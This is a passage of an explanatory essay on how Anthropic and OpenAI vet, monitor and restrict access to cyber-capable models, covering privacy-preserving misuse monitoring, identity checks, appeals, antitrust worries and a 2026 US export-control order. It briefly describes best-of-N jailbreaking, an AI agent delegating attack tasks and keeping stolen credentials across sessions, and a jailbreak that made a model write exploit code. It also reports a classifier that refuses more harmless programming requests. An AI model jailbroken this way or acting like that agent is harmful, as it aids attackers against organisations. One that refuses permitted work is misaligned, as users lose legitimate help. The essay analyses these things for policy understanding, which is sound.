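This misses some attacks that are spread across many requests, because a filter that deletes each request as soon as it has checked it can't link one to another. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same request, often hundreds of times, until one version gets past the safeguards. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in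 which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic therefore began keeping prompts and answers from its strongest models for 30 days, even for customers with ZDR. Nothing changed for consumer accounts, because Anthropic already stored their chats. Its staff can't read the business data by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged conversations, and each access is recorded in a log that they can't alter.

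Many businesses found the policy hard to accept. Lawyers, banks and drug companies often work under rules that limit who may see privileged documents, market-sensitive information or safety reports, and an AI company's reviewers aren't among the people allowed to see them.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's answer, which it announced in September and designed with more than 100 customers, was to let the customer store the data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* and Pogorelec explain how it works. Take a bank that uses Claude:

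1. An employee or an AI agent sends Claude a prompt and gets an answer as usual.
2. The prompt and answer go into storage in the bank's own cloud account, under encryption keys that the bank controls. Anthropic keeps no copy after the transfer.
3. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen a login.
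4. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers. The bank's security team collects it and looks up the conversations in its own storage.

Anthropic's software still scans everything, but no employee of Anthropic or the cloud provider reads it. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud provider runs the monitoring and the data never leaves its environment. Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a bank that wants all three has to switch on each one.

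The system opened as a public beta in November. Organisations have to apply, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that completing the form doesn't guarantee access. The system doesn't cover everything Claude can do. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company won't accept large batches of requests from these customers or run its hosted agents for them. If they let Claude execute code on Anthropic's servers, Anthropic may keep the data for up to 30 days, and it tells customers not to rely on the system to block such features. A developer could therefore accidentally use a feature that the bank's privacy arrangement doesn't cover.

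A more troubling exception in the same documentation is that Anthropic may keep flagged prompts and answers for up to two years, even with ZDR. That is hard to reconcile with a system in which flagged conversations stay with the customer, and the wording doesn't make clear whether Enterprise Frontier Safeguards customers are exempt.

Sending alerts to the customer makes sense when the customer is the victim, for example because a thief has stolen an API key or an agent has started breaking into internal databases. A customer such as a bank can identify which employee was involved and knows what they were supposed to be doing, while Anthropic could only guess. But if the customer is a front company for an intelligence service, the alert goes to the attacker. The design therefore relies on Anthropic to choose trustworthy customers at the start.

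### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its own system, Private Safety Processing, in August, while Anthropic's 30-day rule was in force. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* compared the two policies. OpenAI's system also searches for patterns across stored conversations without showing them to staff, but it divides the information differently. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only the category and severity of the suspected misuse, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account.

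This copes better with a dishonest customer, because OpenAI also receives the alert. It may be worse for an honest security firm. A signal that amounts to "exploit development, high severity" also fits an authorised tester's routine work, and OpenAI's staff can't open the conversation to see the permission letter from the system's owner. The firm can clear its name by choosing to share the relevant records with OpenAI, so in a grey-zone case its privacy may last only until the first false alarm.

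| Arrangement | Who stores the prompts | What the AI company's staff can see | Who qualifies | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic, or the cloud provider on some platforms | Flagged conversations, through approved reviewers | The default for its strongest models | In force since June |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | No prompts or answers, if the customer chooses fully automated review | Organisations that Anthropic approves | Public beta |
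| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | The customer | Category and severity of an alert | API customers that OpenAI approves | Available |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI, in encrypted form | Category and severity, and the content if the law requires human review | Customers that OpenAI notifies in writing | Available |

OpenAI already requires organisations to set up Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber in a project with ZDR.

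The promise has exceptions too. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that a person can review them, because the law requires it to report such material. It also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from a specific customer for specific models when that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI must first notify the customer in writing, which would presumably lead an organisation planning an attack to stop using the service. After the notice, OpenAI's staff may read flagged conversations.

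Customers of either company have to trust that the monitoring software does only what its operator describes. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk on OpenAI's research in this area, Tetali argues that technical guarantees can be stronger than a written policy. The methods he discusses include confidential computing, in which a processor runs a program in protected memory that even the machine's owner can't read, and remote attestation, in which the processor signs a statement of exactly which program it is running. A customer could check that statement before releasing the key to its data.

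Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because a customer that has approved one version of the monitoring software must either approve the next one or trust that OpenAI changed nothing important. A company fighting attackers may need to update its software every day.

### Looking for patterns in groups of chats

Each customer's storage holds only that customer's conversations, which makes it harder to spot an operation spread over many customers. Anthropic can look for such operations with Clio, a tool that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in 2024. It lets analysts study what large numbers of people do with Claude without reading individual chats. The Anthropic Economic Index, the source of Wybitul's estimate for questions about pathogens, also uses Clio.

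Claude first summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out names and other private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups that contain too few people or conversations, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for anything that could identify someone. The analysts see each group's size and description, such as one about debugging web applications.

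Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on about 20,000 artificial chats whose topics they already knew, and it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy. In real use, it uncovered a network of automated accounts that were generating spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation had broken the rules, but the accounts used similar prompts. Anthropic removed the accounts. Clio also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's filters, which had flagged some ordinary programming questions about security and networking as possible hacking.

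Anthropic must have been able to trace the group back to its accounts to remove the spam network, so the anonymity protects users from analysts but not from enforcement. The minimum group size also makes rare attackers harder to find. One person planning to break into a water company may be too unusual to appear at all, even though a thousand spam accounts form an obvious group.

Clio also needs stored conversations, and its published study used ones from Claude's Free and Pro plans. Neither Enterprise Frontier Safeguards nor ZDR covers those plans. A freelance tester on a consumer subscription therefore shows Anthropic her passport and leaves her prompts on its servers, while a bank can use the same models without leaving its prompts there.

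## Who is left out, and who decides?

A bank that uses Claude can apply for any of Anthropic's access tiers, while a freelance tester can apply only for the lowest. Other people can't get into any tier, for example because they have no passport or are unwilling to have their face scanned. A requirement reduces misuse only if the people who fail it are more likely than others to be attackers, and several of these requirements identify attackers poorly.

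### Documents and countries

Both companies ask for an original, physical document issued by a government. OpenAI accepts residence permits and employment authorisation cards as well as passports, which helps migrants, but the documents must come from countries and territories it supports. The World Bank's ID4D programme estimated in its 2021 dataset that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. Few of them are likely to want an AI model's help with exploits, so the more common problem among probable applicants may be software that mishandles a valid document.

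In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, Chenchaohsun told OpenAI's forum that the verification page had locked after the software misread a document's language. The user wanted to try again with a passport but couldn't, and support sent what looked like automated replies. In *Organization Verification Blocked after Identity Mismatch*, one failed face match blocked an entire business, apparently because the wrong member of staff had taken the selfie. Other owners of the account then tried and were told that verification was "not available to your organization".

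People with valid passports may also be refused because of the country that issued them. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a developer asked OpenAI whether it accepted Russian passports, and whether holding one ruled a person out wherever they lived. A reply pointed out that Persona gives very little information about which countries it supports or why. OpenAI says Daybreak isn't available in every region. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

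People's names can also cause false matches in sanctions screening. Persona's screening for OpenAI covers more than 100 lists, according to Biometric Update, and nearly all of Persona's matches are false. OpenAI can send flagged people to a manual review, so a false match may only delay their access.

Sanctions law requires some of these exclusions, and a company can't waive that requirement. But a person's nationality is weak evidence of intent, and a state-backed group can obtain documents from another country.

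### Employers, certificates and money

AppSec Santa, whose writer Anthropic approved within an afternoon, guessed from a small number of cases that early approvals favoured public work tied to a specific organisation, such as published research, credit for finding flaws or a security firm with customers. Anthropic now says independent researchers and bug bounty hunters can apply, but warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough evidence. A tester who has spent ten years on confidential contracts may have less public evidence to offer than a newcomer with a blog.

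Using a work email address can also make access harder to keep. *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* describes a user who had held access since April, but whose work email address was ineligible for the account security OpenAI was about to require. Support suggested using a personal address. The user opened a new account and passed Persona's identity check but still didn't get access. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account, so the earlier approval may have blocked the new account.

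Certificates matter most to small testing firms. A firm without an accreditation or credit for finding a flaw needs two testers with offensive-security qualifications. For one of these, the OSCP, OffSec charged more than $1,500 for the course and exam in 2025. That is an ordinary business expense in London but several months' wages in some countries.

The security rules are also harder on small firms, because part of the cost is the same whatever the firm's size. Suppose the network controls and paperwork cost $15,000 to set up. That is $200 per user for a firm with 75 approved users, but $2,500 per user for a firm with six.

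Much smaller sums may deter volunteers. Neither company accepts individuals on free plans, and OpenAI's applicants also have to buy a hardware key. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites open-source maintainers, non-profits and critical infrastructure organisations to ask for subsidised access, but promises neither funding nor approval.

### People who refuse the face scan

In *Why do some models require verification?*, a user said that nobody in their organisation wanted to go through Persona's camera check. OpenAI makes no exceptions for people who object. The user had no administrator rights and so was stuck on GPT-4.1, an older model, but reported being able to use GPT-5.2 Pro and not GPT-5. If that is right, OpenAI required the check for the weaker model, which is hard to explain as a safety measure.

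Refusing a face scan is poor evidence of bad intent. Security professionals may refuse because they know better than most people how often stored data leaks, while a criminal can avoid the scan by buying a verified account. A missing certificate gives the company some reason to doubt that an applicant does security work. But the company learns almost nothing about an applicant who declines a selfie or whose passport the software misreads, and it still turns them away.

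### How many applicants do the companies reject?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish how many people apply to its cyber scheme, how many it approves or how long applicants wait. Anthropic doesn't say how far reviews for Red Team Access are overrunning their two-week target, or how often its safeguards still block approved customers from doing permitted work.

These numbers could change the case for vetting. In the earlier example with a million applicants, when 95 percent of legitimate applicants passed instead of 80 percent, vetting became better than open access at half the harm per attacker. Outsiders can't tell whether either company's real figure is closer to 95 percent or to 50.

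A high rejection rate could mean that reviewers are careful or that they are careless, so the results of second attempts would be more informative. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, the rejected researcher said that a colleague on the same team had been approved after a few tries on different devices. Anthropic had approved the researcher immediately. If many people fail and then pass with the same job and documents, the first decisions were probably mistakes. Both companies should be able to check this in their own records.

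### Who sets the rules?

Anthropic and OpenAI write the entry criteria, judge the applications, sell the access and can take it away. By contrast, an exam board that certifies electricians doesn't usually sell them cable. In a RUSI commentary in June, Louise Marie Hurel asked who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. She accepted that there are reasonable arguments for tiers but objected that each company had improvised its own.

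The companies still set the tiers, although the US government helps review applicants for Anthropic's highest one. Anthropic has become fairly specific about its criteria since Hurel wrote, but meeting them doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI still names only broad factors. It says some individuals may have Red access "as an exception", but individuals can't apply for it, and OpenAI doesn't explain how those who have it got it.

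Recourse is the weakest part of both schemes. If Anthropic rejects an application, the person can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. Anthropic also gives people several attempts at the identity check, followed by a help form. Its own Safeguards team hears appeals against bans. OpenAI says its support staff can't override a verification decision or describe the checks behind it. Support staff told the rejected researcher that the scheme allowed no retries or appeals. OpenAI now says some applicants may get another attempt if the verification page offers one.

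After OpenAI's technical fault in August, support staff could do little for several approved users who lost access. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user described losing access without notice after having it for more than a month. Support confirmed that the fault was the cause and advised the user to reapply. OpenAI then found the user "ineligible", and support said it could neither restore the old approval nor change the new result, which it called "definitive". In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, another user reported losing access a day after getting it. OpenAI may have approved these users by mistake, rejected them by mistake or changed its requirements in between, and they had no way to find out which.

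Keeping some details of a rejection secret makes sense, because a forger who learns that the software noticed a wrong font will correct it. But that doesn't justify refusing to tell an applicant that her country isn't supported or that she has already verified another account.

Even a government body may be unable to insist on access, and a freelance tester has much less bargaining power. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one.

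### Does restricted access concentrate power?

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made an early version of the argument that restricting access to AI concentrates power. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he was responding to proposals to license the development of the most powerful models.

He argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool will never do harm, whether a pen, a computer or an AI model. A company that has to guarantee safety must therefore keep the full model to itself and let the public use it only through a narrow service. People inside the company can still study and modify the model and use it to build better ones, so their lead grows. Everyone else who cares about money or power then has a strong reason to train their own model, which he thought would cost about $100 million, or to steal one. He concludes that power ends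 up with the rich and the unscrupulous, and that companies have an incentive to gain control of a licensing board.

Howard would rather regulate harmful uses and give many people the full models, because he thinks most people would use them to create and protect. He points to cybersecurity as a field where broad participation has helped find and counter threats.

Part of this has happened. Chinese developers have trained strong models, and Anthropic says some of them did so partly by copying Claude. But several of those developers publish their weights, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the leaders, so the insiders' lead hasn't yet become as permanent as Howard feared.

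Tiered access creates a group of vetted users between the company's insiders and the public. Even customers with Specialized Access don't get the weights to study or modify, so the company keeps the advantage that worried Howard most. Vetting concentrated power if Anthropic would otherwise have released Mythos to everyone, but it spread some power to about 200 organisations, and then to individuals, if the company would otherwise have kept the model for its own staff.

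### Head starts for large companies

The first companies in Project Glasswing included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Nvidia, according to Fortune (2026). Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, argues that the project could break Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade. She is concerned that the technical information partners share could lead them to align their behaviour in the market, and that they may amount to a group that refuses to deal with outsiders.

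Mozilla, whose Firefox competes with Google's Chrome, had early access to Mythos as well as Google, so Singh's example of Google securing its browser while competitors waited doesn't fit what happened. Her point about security firms is harder to answer, because CrowdStrike had the model in April, while a small consultancy competing for the same clients had to wait until October to apply through the ordinary vetting scheme. She also couldn't see how Anthropic had decided who maintains critical infrastructure, since Meta and Oracle were left out.

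The legal question depends partly on who chose the members, because Section 1 covers agreements between separate companies. Singh's case is much stronger if the partners helped decide whom to exclude than if Anthropic alone chose its customers, which American law usually allows.

Large companies clearly had an opportunity to benefit, but nobody appears to have shown that a partner won business because of its six-month start, or that an excluded firm lost any.

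Anthropic also has a conflict of interest that Singh doesn't discuss. It sells its own scanning product, Claude Security, and it decides which security companies may build services on its less restricted models. There is no public evidence that it has rejected a company for competing with it. But Anthropic doesn't promise to give reasons, so a rejected competitor might never know whether that was why.

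### Protection against copying

Anthropic's stated motive for ordinary identity checks is at least partly commercial. In February it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in order to train their own models. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may have looked ordinary on their own. Anthropic responded partly by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most often. Students, researchers and new companies now face stricter checks because of the three competitors' alleged conduct.

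Anthropic presents this mainly as a matter of national security, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. It also says that copying lets a competitor gain abilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them, which would worry any business.

OpenAI has been less open about this. Outsiders such as Forrester and Business Standard (2025) suggested that its 2025 checks on organisations also protect its intellectual property. A commenter in the thread about the camera check thought OpenAI wanted to make bans last a lifetime. Both claims are inferences from what the check can do.

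A check adopted for commercial reasons may still help against attackers, since resellers' fraudulent accounts can serve both distillers and criminals. But even a sincere safety motive doesn't show that a check works. Anthropic could provide evidence by publishing how many fraudulent accounts it found before and after tightening verification, but it doesn't appear to have done so.

Knowing a company's motive helps predict which mistakes it will hurry to correct. Anthropic may lose a lot of money if a competitor copies Claude through a false student account, but it loses only one subscription if it wrongly rejects a real student.

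Wrongly blocked professionals can switch to other models. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reported in July that some security researchers were leaving the American companies for open-weight models, including Chinese ones. Nobody appears to have counted how many have left. If many have, the restrictions are reducing the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI that critics worry about, but they are also moving defenders to models that no company monitors.

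### Would anyone get access without the tiers?

OpenAI says on its application form for organisations that knowing more about who members are and what they do lets it offer higher-risk capabilities to more defenders. It doesn't expect this to prevent all misuse. Anthropic made a stronger claim about Mythos in June, when it said that releasing such abilities to everyone would require safeguards that, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built. If that was right, the alternative to vetting was to keep the model inside the company, which would have concentrated access even further.

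Outsiders can't verify what Anthropic would have done, but its conduct fits the claim. It could have made more money by selling Mythos to everyone in April, but it didn't. Access has also widened a great deal since then. Anthropic's April application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention from vetting, but those with an exemption are now eligible. Open-source maintainers and other individuals have been able to apply for Mythos since the October expansion, which Claims Journal covered in *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

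This is a good answer to the charge that the schemes exist to serve large partners. It is less reassuring for someone who needs access next year, because the companies widened access voluntarily and can narrow it again. OpenAI has already launched models on which individual members get no extra latitude.

### Which remedies would help?

| Remedy | What it would fix | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
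| Published criteria | Guesswork about who qualifies, unexplained exceptions | Mistakes in applying the criteria |
| Reasons for refusal | Technical faults, wrong account types, missing evidence | Cases where the company won't reconsider |
| Independent appeal | Mistaken or self-interested decisions | People who fail a bad rule |
| Outside accreditation | One company acting as both judge and seller | The accreditor's fees and its own mistakes |
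| Common standards | Contradictory decisions, repeated applications | Any error in the shared standard |

Giving reasons for refusals would probably help the most people for the least money. The companies could sort refusals into a few categories, such as "document unreadable", "country not supported" and "not enough evidence of security work", and keep the signs of forgery secret. The user who switched from a work account to a personal one would at least have known what to fix. Anthropic already publishes detailed criteria, and OpenAI could do the same for Red, including for the individuals who have it as an exception.

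An appeal needs a reviewer who can overturn the decision. The workload should be manageable. If a company rejects 5,000 people a year, a tenth of them appeal and each appeal takes two hours, the reviews would take 1,000 hours, or about half of one full-time job. Making the reviewer independent would be harder, because Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve the final decision for themselves and would have to agree in their terms to accept an outsider's. Independent review would be most valuable for security companies that compete with either of them, and for people who lose access they already rely on.

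Under outside accreditation, a professional body would decide who is qualified, and the AI company would accept its certificate. Anthropic already does a little of this when it counts CREST accreditation as evidence. The AI company would no longer judge its own competitors, but the professional body would become a gatekeeper itself. It might charge fees that small firms can't afford, or listen mainly to the established firms among its members. Several accreditors would reduce these risks.

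Common standards would spare testers from proving the same facts to every company in a different format. Hurel thinks they would also help AI companies resist a government that tried to impose special terms on one of them. She concedes that standards bodies are slow and suggests that companies first agree on the minimum they will disclose, including what triggers a review and what a "trusted" designation requires.

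But if competitors agree on whom to refuse, they come close to the collective refusal to deal that Singh warns about. She suggests asking the US Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department gives its view of a planned collaboration. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department quickly issued several to companies working together to supply protective equipment and medicines. For Glasswing, she would like the process to examine how long access stays exclusive and to limit shared information to security risks. A letter makes later enforcement much less likely but doesn't rule it out. AI companies could use the same process to agree on standards of evidence while still making their own decisions about applicants.

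None of the five remedies is enough for someone who has no accepted document or won't have their face scanned, because a company can apply those rules correctly and still shut them out. These people need another way to qualify. For example, the maintainer of a well-known open-source project could prove control of the project's account by publishing a code that the AI company supplies. That would link the application to years of public work without requiring a passport. But people are somewhat less deterred from misuse when the company doesn't know their legal name, so this method would suit the lowest tier better than the tiers for offensive work.

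## What happens when governments control access?

Anthropic and OpenAI write the rules for their access tiers, but a government can overrule them. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models away from foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it turned both models off for everyone.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Fable was open to the public, while Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

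Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order applied worldwide and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and the law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

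Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood the government to be worried about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this finding was minor because eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. If that is right, the order kept foreigners from using a capability they could easily get elsewhere.

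The government's account is different. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). He said another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does such assessments. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration also says Anthropic failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously. Anthropic says researchers from the centre later tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

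A short halt is defensible when a government has just learned of a jailbreak, because experts need time to test how much it lets people do. But an American could have used the same jailbreak. The order probably singled out foreigners because export law gives the department power over what foreigners receive, not because only foreigners posed a risk.

### Why Anthropic couldn't separate its users

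Anthropic wrote afterwards that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It had been checking some users' identity documents since April, but those checks would have been little help because they covered few accounts and users could pass them without revealing their nationality. Anthropic accepts driving licences, which American states also issue to foreign residents.

Business accounts are even harder, because verifying a company doesn't reveal each employee's nationality. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that many people use a model indirectly. A company may have built Claude into its sales software or an automated agent, so a foreign employee can use the model without logging in to Claude.

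The deadline left no time to check users' nationalities after the order arrived. If 10 million users (an invented figure) had needed checking within 90 minutes, Anthropic would have had to complete about 1,850 checks every second. It could have obeyed the order more narrowly only if it had already recorded everyone's nationality.

### What is a deemed export?

American export law also applies to some disclosures inside the United States. If a company in Texas shows controlled technical data to a Brazilian engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to Brazil, known as a deemed export. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same data to the engineer's home country. The home country is the one where the engineer most recently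 held citizenship or permanent residence.

The ordinary rules don't count permanent residents of the United States as foreign. A French passport alone therefore doesn't show whether its holder needs a licence, because the holder may also have an American green card. An AI company that applied these rules would have to check immigration status as well as citizenship.

The June order was much broader than an ordinary deemed-export rule because it treated every foreign country alike. The department delivered it as an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular customers, but calls the breadth of the letter to Anthropic unprecedented.

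It's also unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export. A Claude user receives answers but not the weights. In 2014, BIS advised that a company doesn't export software by letting people use it online, as long as they don't download it. Two earlier opinions took a similar approach to cloud computing. Software companies have relied on this advice for years, and according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the opinions were still on the BIS website when the department sent its letter.

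Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's hacking abilities make the second ground plausible, but says there is no precedent for using that ground to restrict all foreigners regardless of country.

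A court might have settled these questions. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion, an American legal software company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. Legion argued, among other things, that the order went beyond the government's legal powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. The case therefore ended without a ruling against the department, which can try the same approach again.

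### What changed before the order ended?

The department lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June a second letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign staff also regained access. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access the next day.

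Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new safeguard classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the settlement left all of Fable's users with more unnecessary refusals.

The company also promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, so that officials could test the models and their safeguards before release. It committed to telling officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, sharing its threat reports before publishing them, and providing staff and computing power for joint research.

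None of the changes Anthropic described involved checking users' nationality. The department evidently became willing to let foreigners use Fable without Anthropic first identifying them. The order had framed the dispute as one about foreign access, but it was resolved through safeguards and cooperation.

### Would better identity checks have helped?

If Anthropic had known its users' nationality, it could have kept both models running for Americans. It could also have applied for licences for particular foreign customers, such as a hospital in Canada, instead of negotiating for everyone at once. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need controls to establish AI users' nationality, so the order has already given businesses a reason to collect this information.

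The same records would make it easier for a government to exclude people by category. Once each account lists a nationality, a company can block one country's citizens with a small change to its software. The government could later order such a block over a trade dispute, and the company could not cite technical difficulty as a reason to delay.

The shutdown may also have ended sooner because it was so broad. American businesses lost Fable along with everyone else, and within a week two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress demanded an explanation. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked what evidence the department had, whether open-weight models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. An order that cut off only foreigners would have hurt few American voters, so Congress might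 have cared less and the order might have lasted longer. Nobody can test this guess, but it is a reason to be wary of assuming that narrower orders are always better.

Anonymous credentials would solve only part of the problem. A user's phone could prove that its owner was a US citizen without revealing who the owner was, so Anthropic could have restricted Fable to citizens without storing any passports. But people could still be excluded as members of a group, because the proof would reveal the attribute that the government wanted to use.

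A company can protect users somewhat by deleting their nationality after an identity check and keeping only the result. It would then have to ask again before it could sort users by nationality, which would give them time to object or go to court. But without those records, another sudden order could shut out everyone again. That risk seems reasonable while the legal limits on such orders are so unclear, although a hospital that depends on the model might disagree.

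Anthropic's terms already allow it to collect nationality from some users. Its updated privacy policy, which mentions citizenship and nationality, came out on 8 June, four days before Lutnick's letter, PPC Land reports. That date doesn't fit with HSF Kramer's presumption that Anthropic added the two categories because of the order. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic also said the identity checks were "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. Whatever the original reason for the change, permission to collect the data would be useful to a company facing another such order.

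### Early access for the government

Ten days before the order, President Trump had set out a gentler approach. His executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary scheme within 60 days. It would work as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities.
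2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The executive order says that none of this authorises a mandatory licence for releasing an AI model. Ten days later, Anthropic needed a licence under a different law to give Fable to any foreigner. Kessler linked the two in July, when he was asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. He said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. That gives developers reason to expect the bureau to use those tools if they decline to take part.

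OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-5.6, which it released on 26 June to a small group of partners at the government's request. It told officials who the partners were, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes them as government-approved. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step towards wider release, and Axios reports that the company considered the government's reviews unsustainable.

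There is a good argument for government involvement in choosing partners. Company vetting works worst against states, but an intelligence agency may know that a testing firm's director works for a foreign military, which a passport check would not reveal. The executive order also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Companies choosing their own partners might overlook such organisations.

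The main danger is favouritism that outsiders can't detect. The Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after a dispute over military uses of its models. Just Security notes speculation that the government was targeting the company. Kessler confirmed that the June order, unlike an ordinary licence application, didn't need other departments' approval. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Because the threshold and the list of approved partners are secret, suspicions of favouritism are hard to disprove.

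Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could be more open by identifying the technical abilities that concern it and publishing them in a temporary export-control category. Every developer would then know in advance when it needed a licence.

### What do officials learn about applicants?

The US government also helps review applicants for Specialized Access, Anthropic's highest tier. Anthropic doesn't say which agencies take part, what information they receive, how long they keep it or whether they can veto an applicant. Existing Glasswing members moving to this tier don't need new approval for current models, so the reviews mainly affect newcomers.

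An application for access could reveal a lot about the applicant. Applicants have to explain why they need the tier, so if officials see a grid operator's whole file, they learn which systems it plans to attack in its tests and how. This is a serious concern for foreign operators, particularly if the NSA takes part, because the NSA spies on foreign networks as well as defending American ones.

No public rule appears to govern this exchange. The executive order protects the confidentiality of the models that developers share, but doesn't mention information about applicants. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits what federal agencies may do with records about individuals, but it protects only US citizens and permanent residents, not companies or foreigners abroad. The Stored Communications Act restricts what some online services may voluntarily tell the government about their customers. If it applies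 here, Anthropic would normally need the applicant's consent to share this information voluntarily. Anthropic could answer most of these questions by listing the agencies and the types of data on the application form.

Applicants also have to satisfy Anthropic about their own governments. In October Anthropic said it considers an organisation's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Foreign applicants have a similar reason to worry about Anthropic, because it had to cut off their access within hours when the US government told it to.

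### Must anyone check their customers by law?

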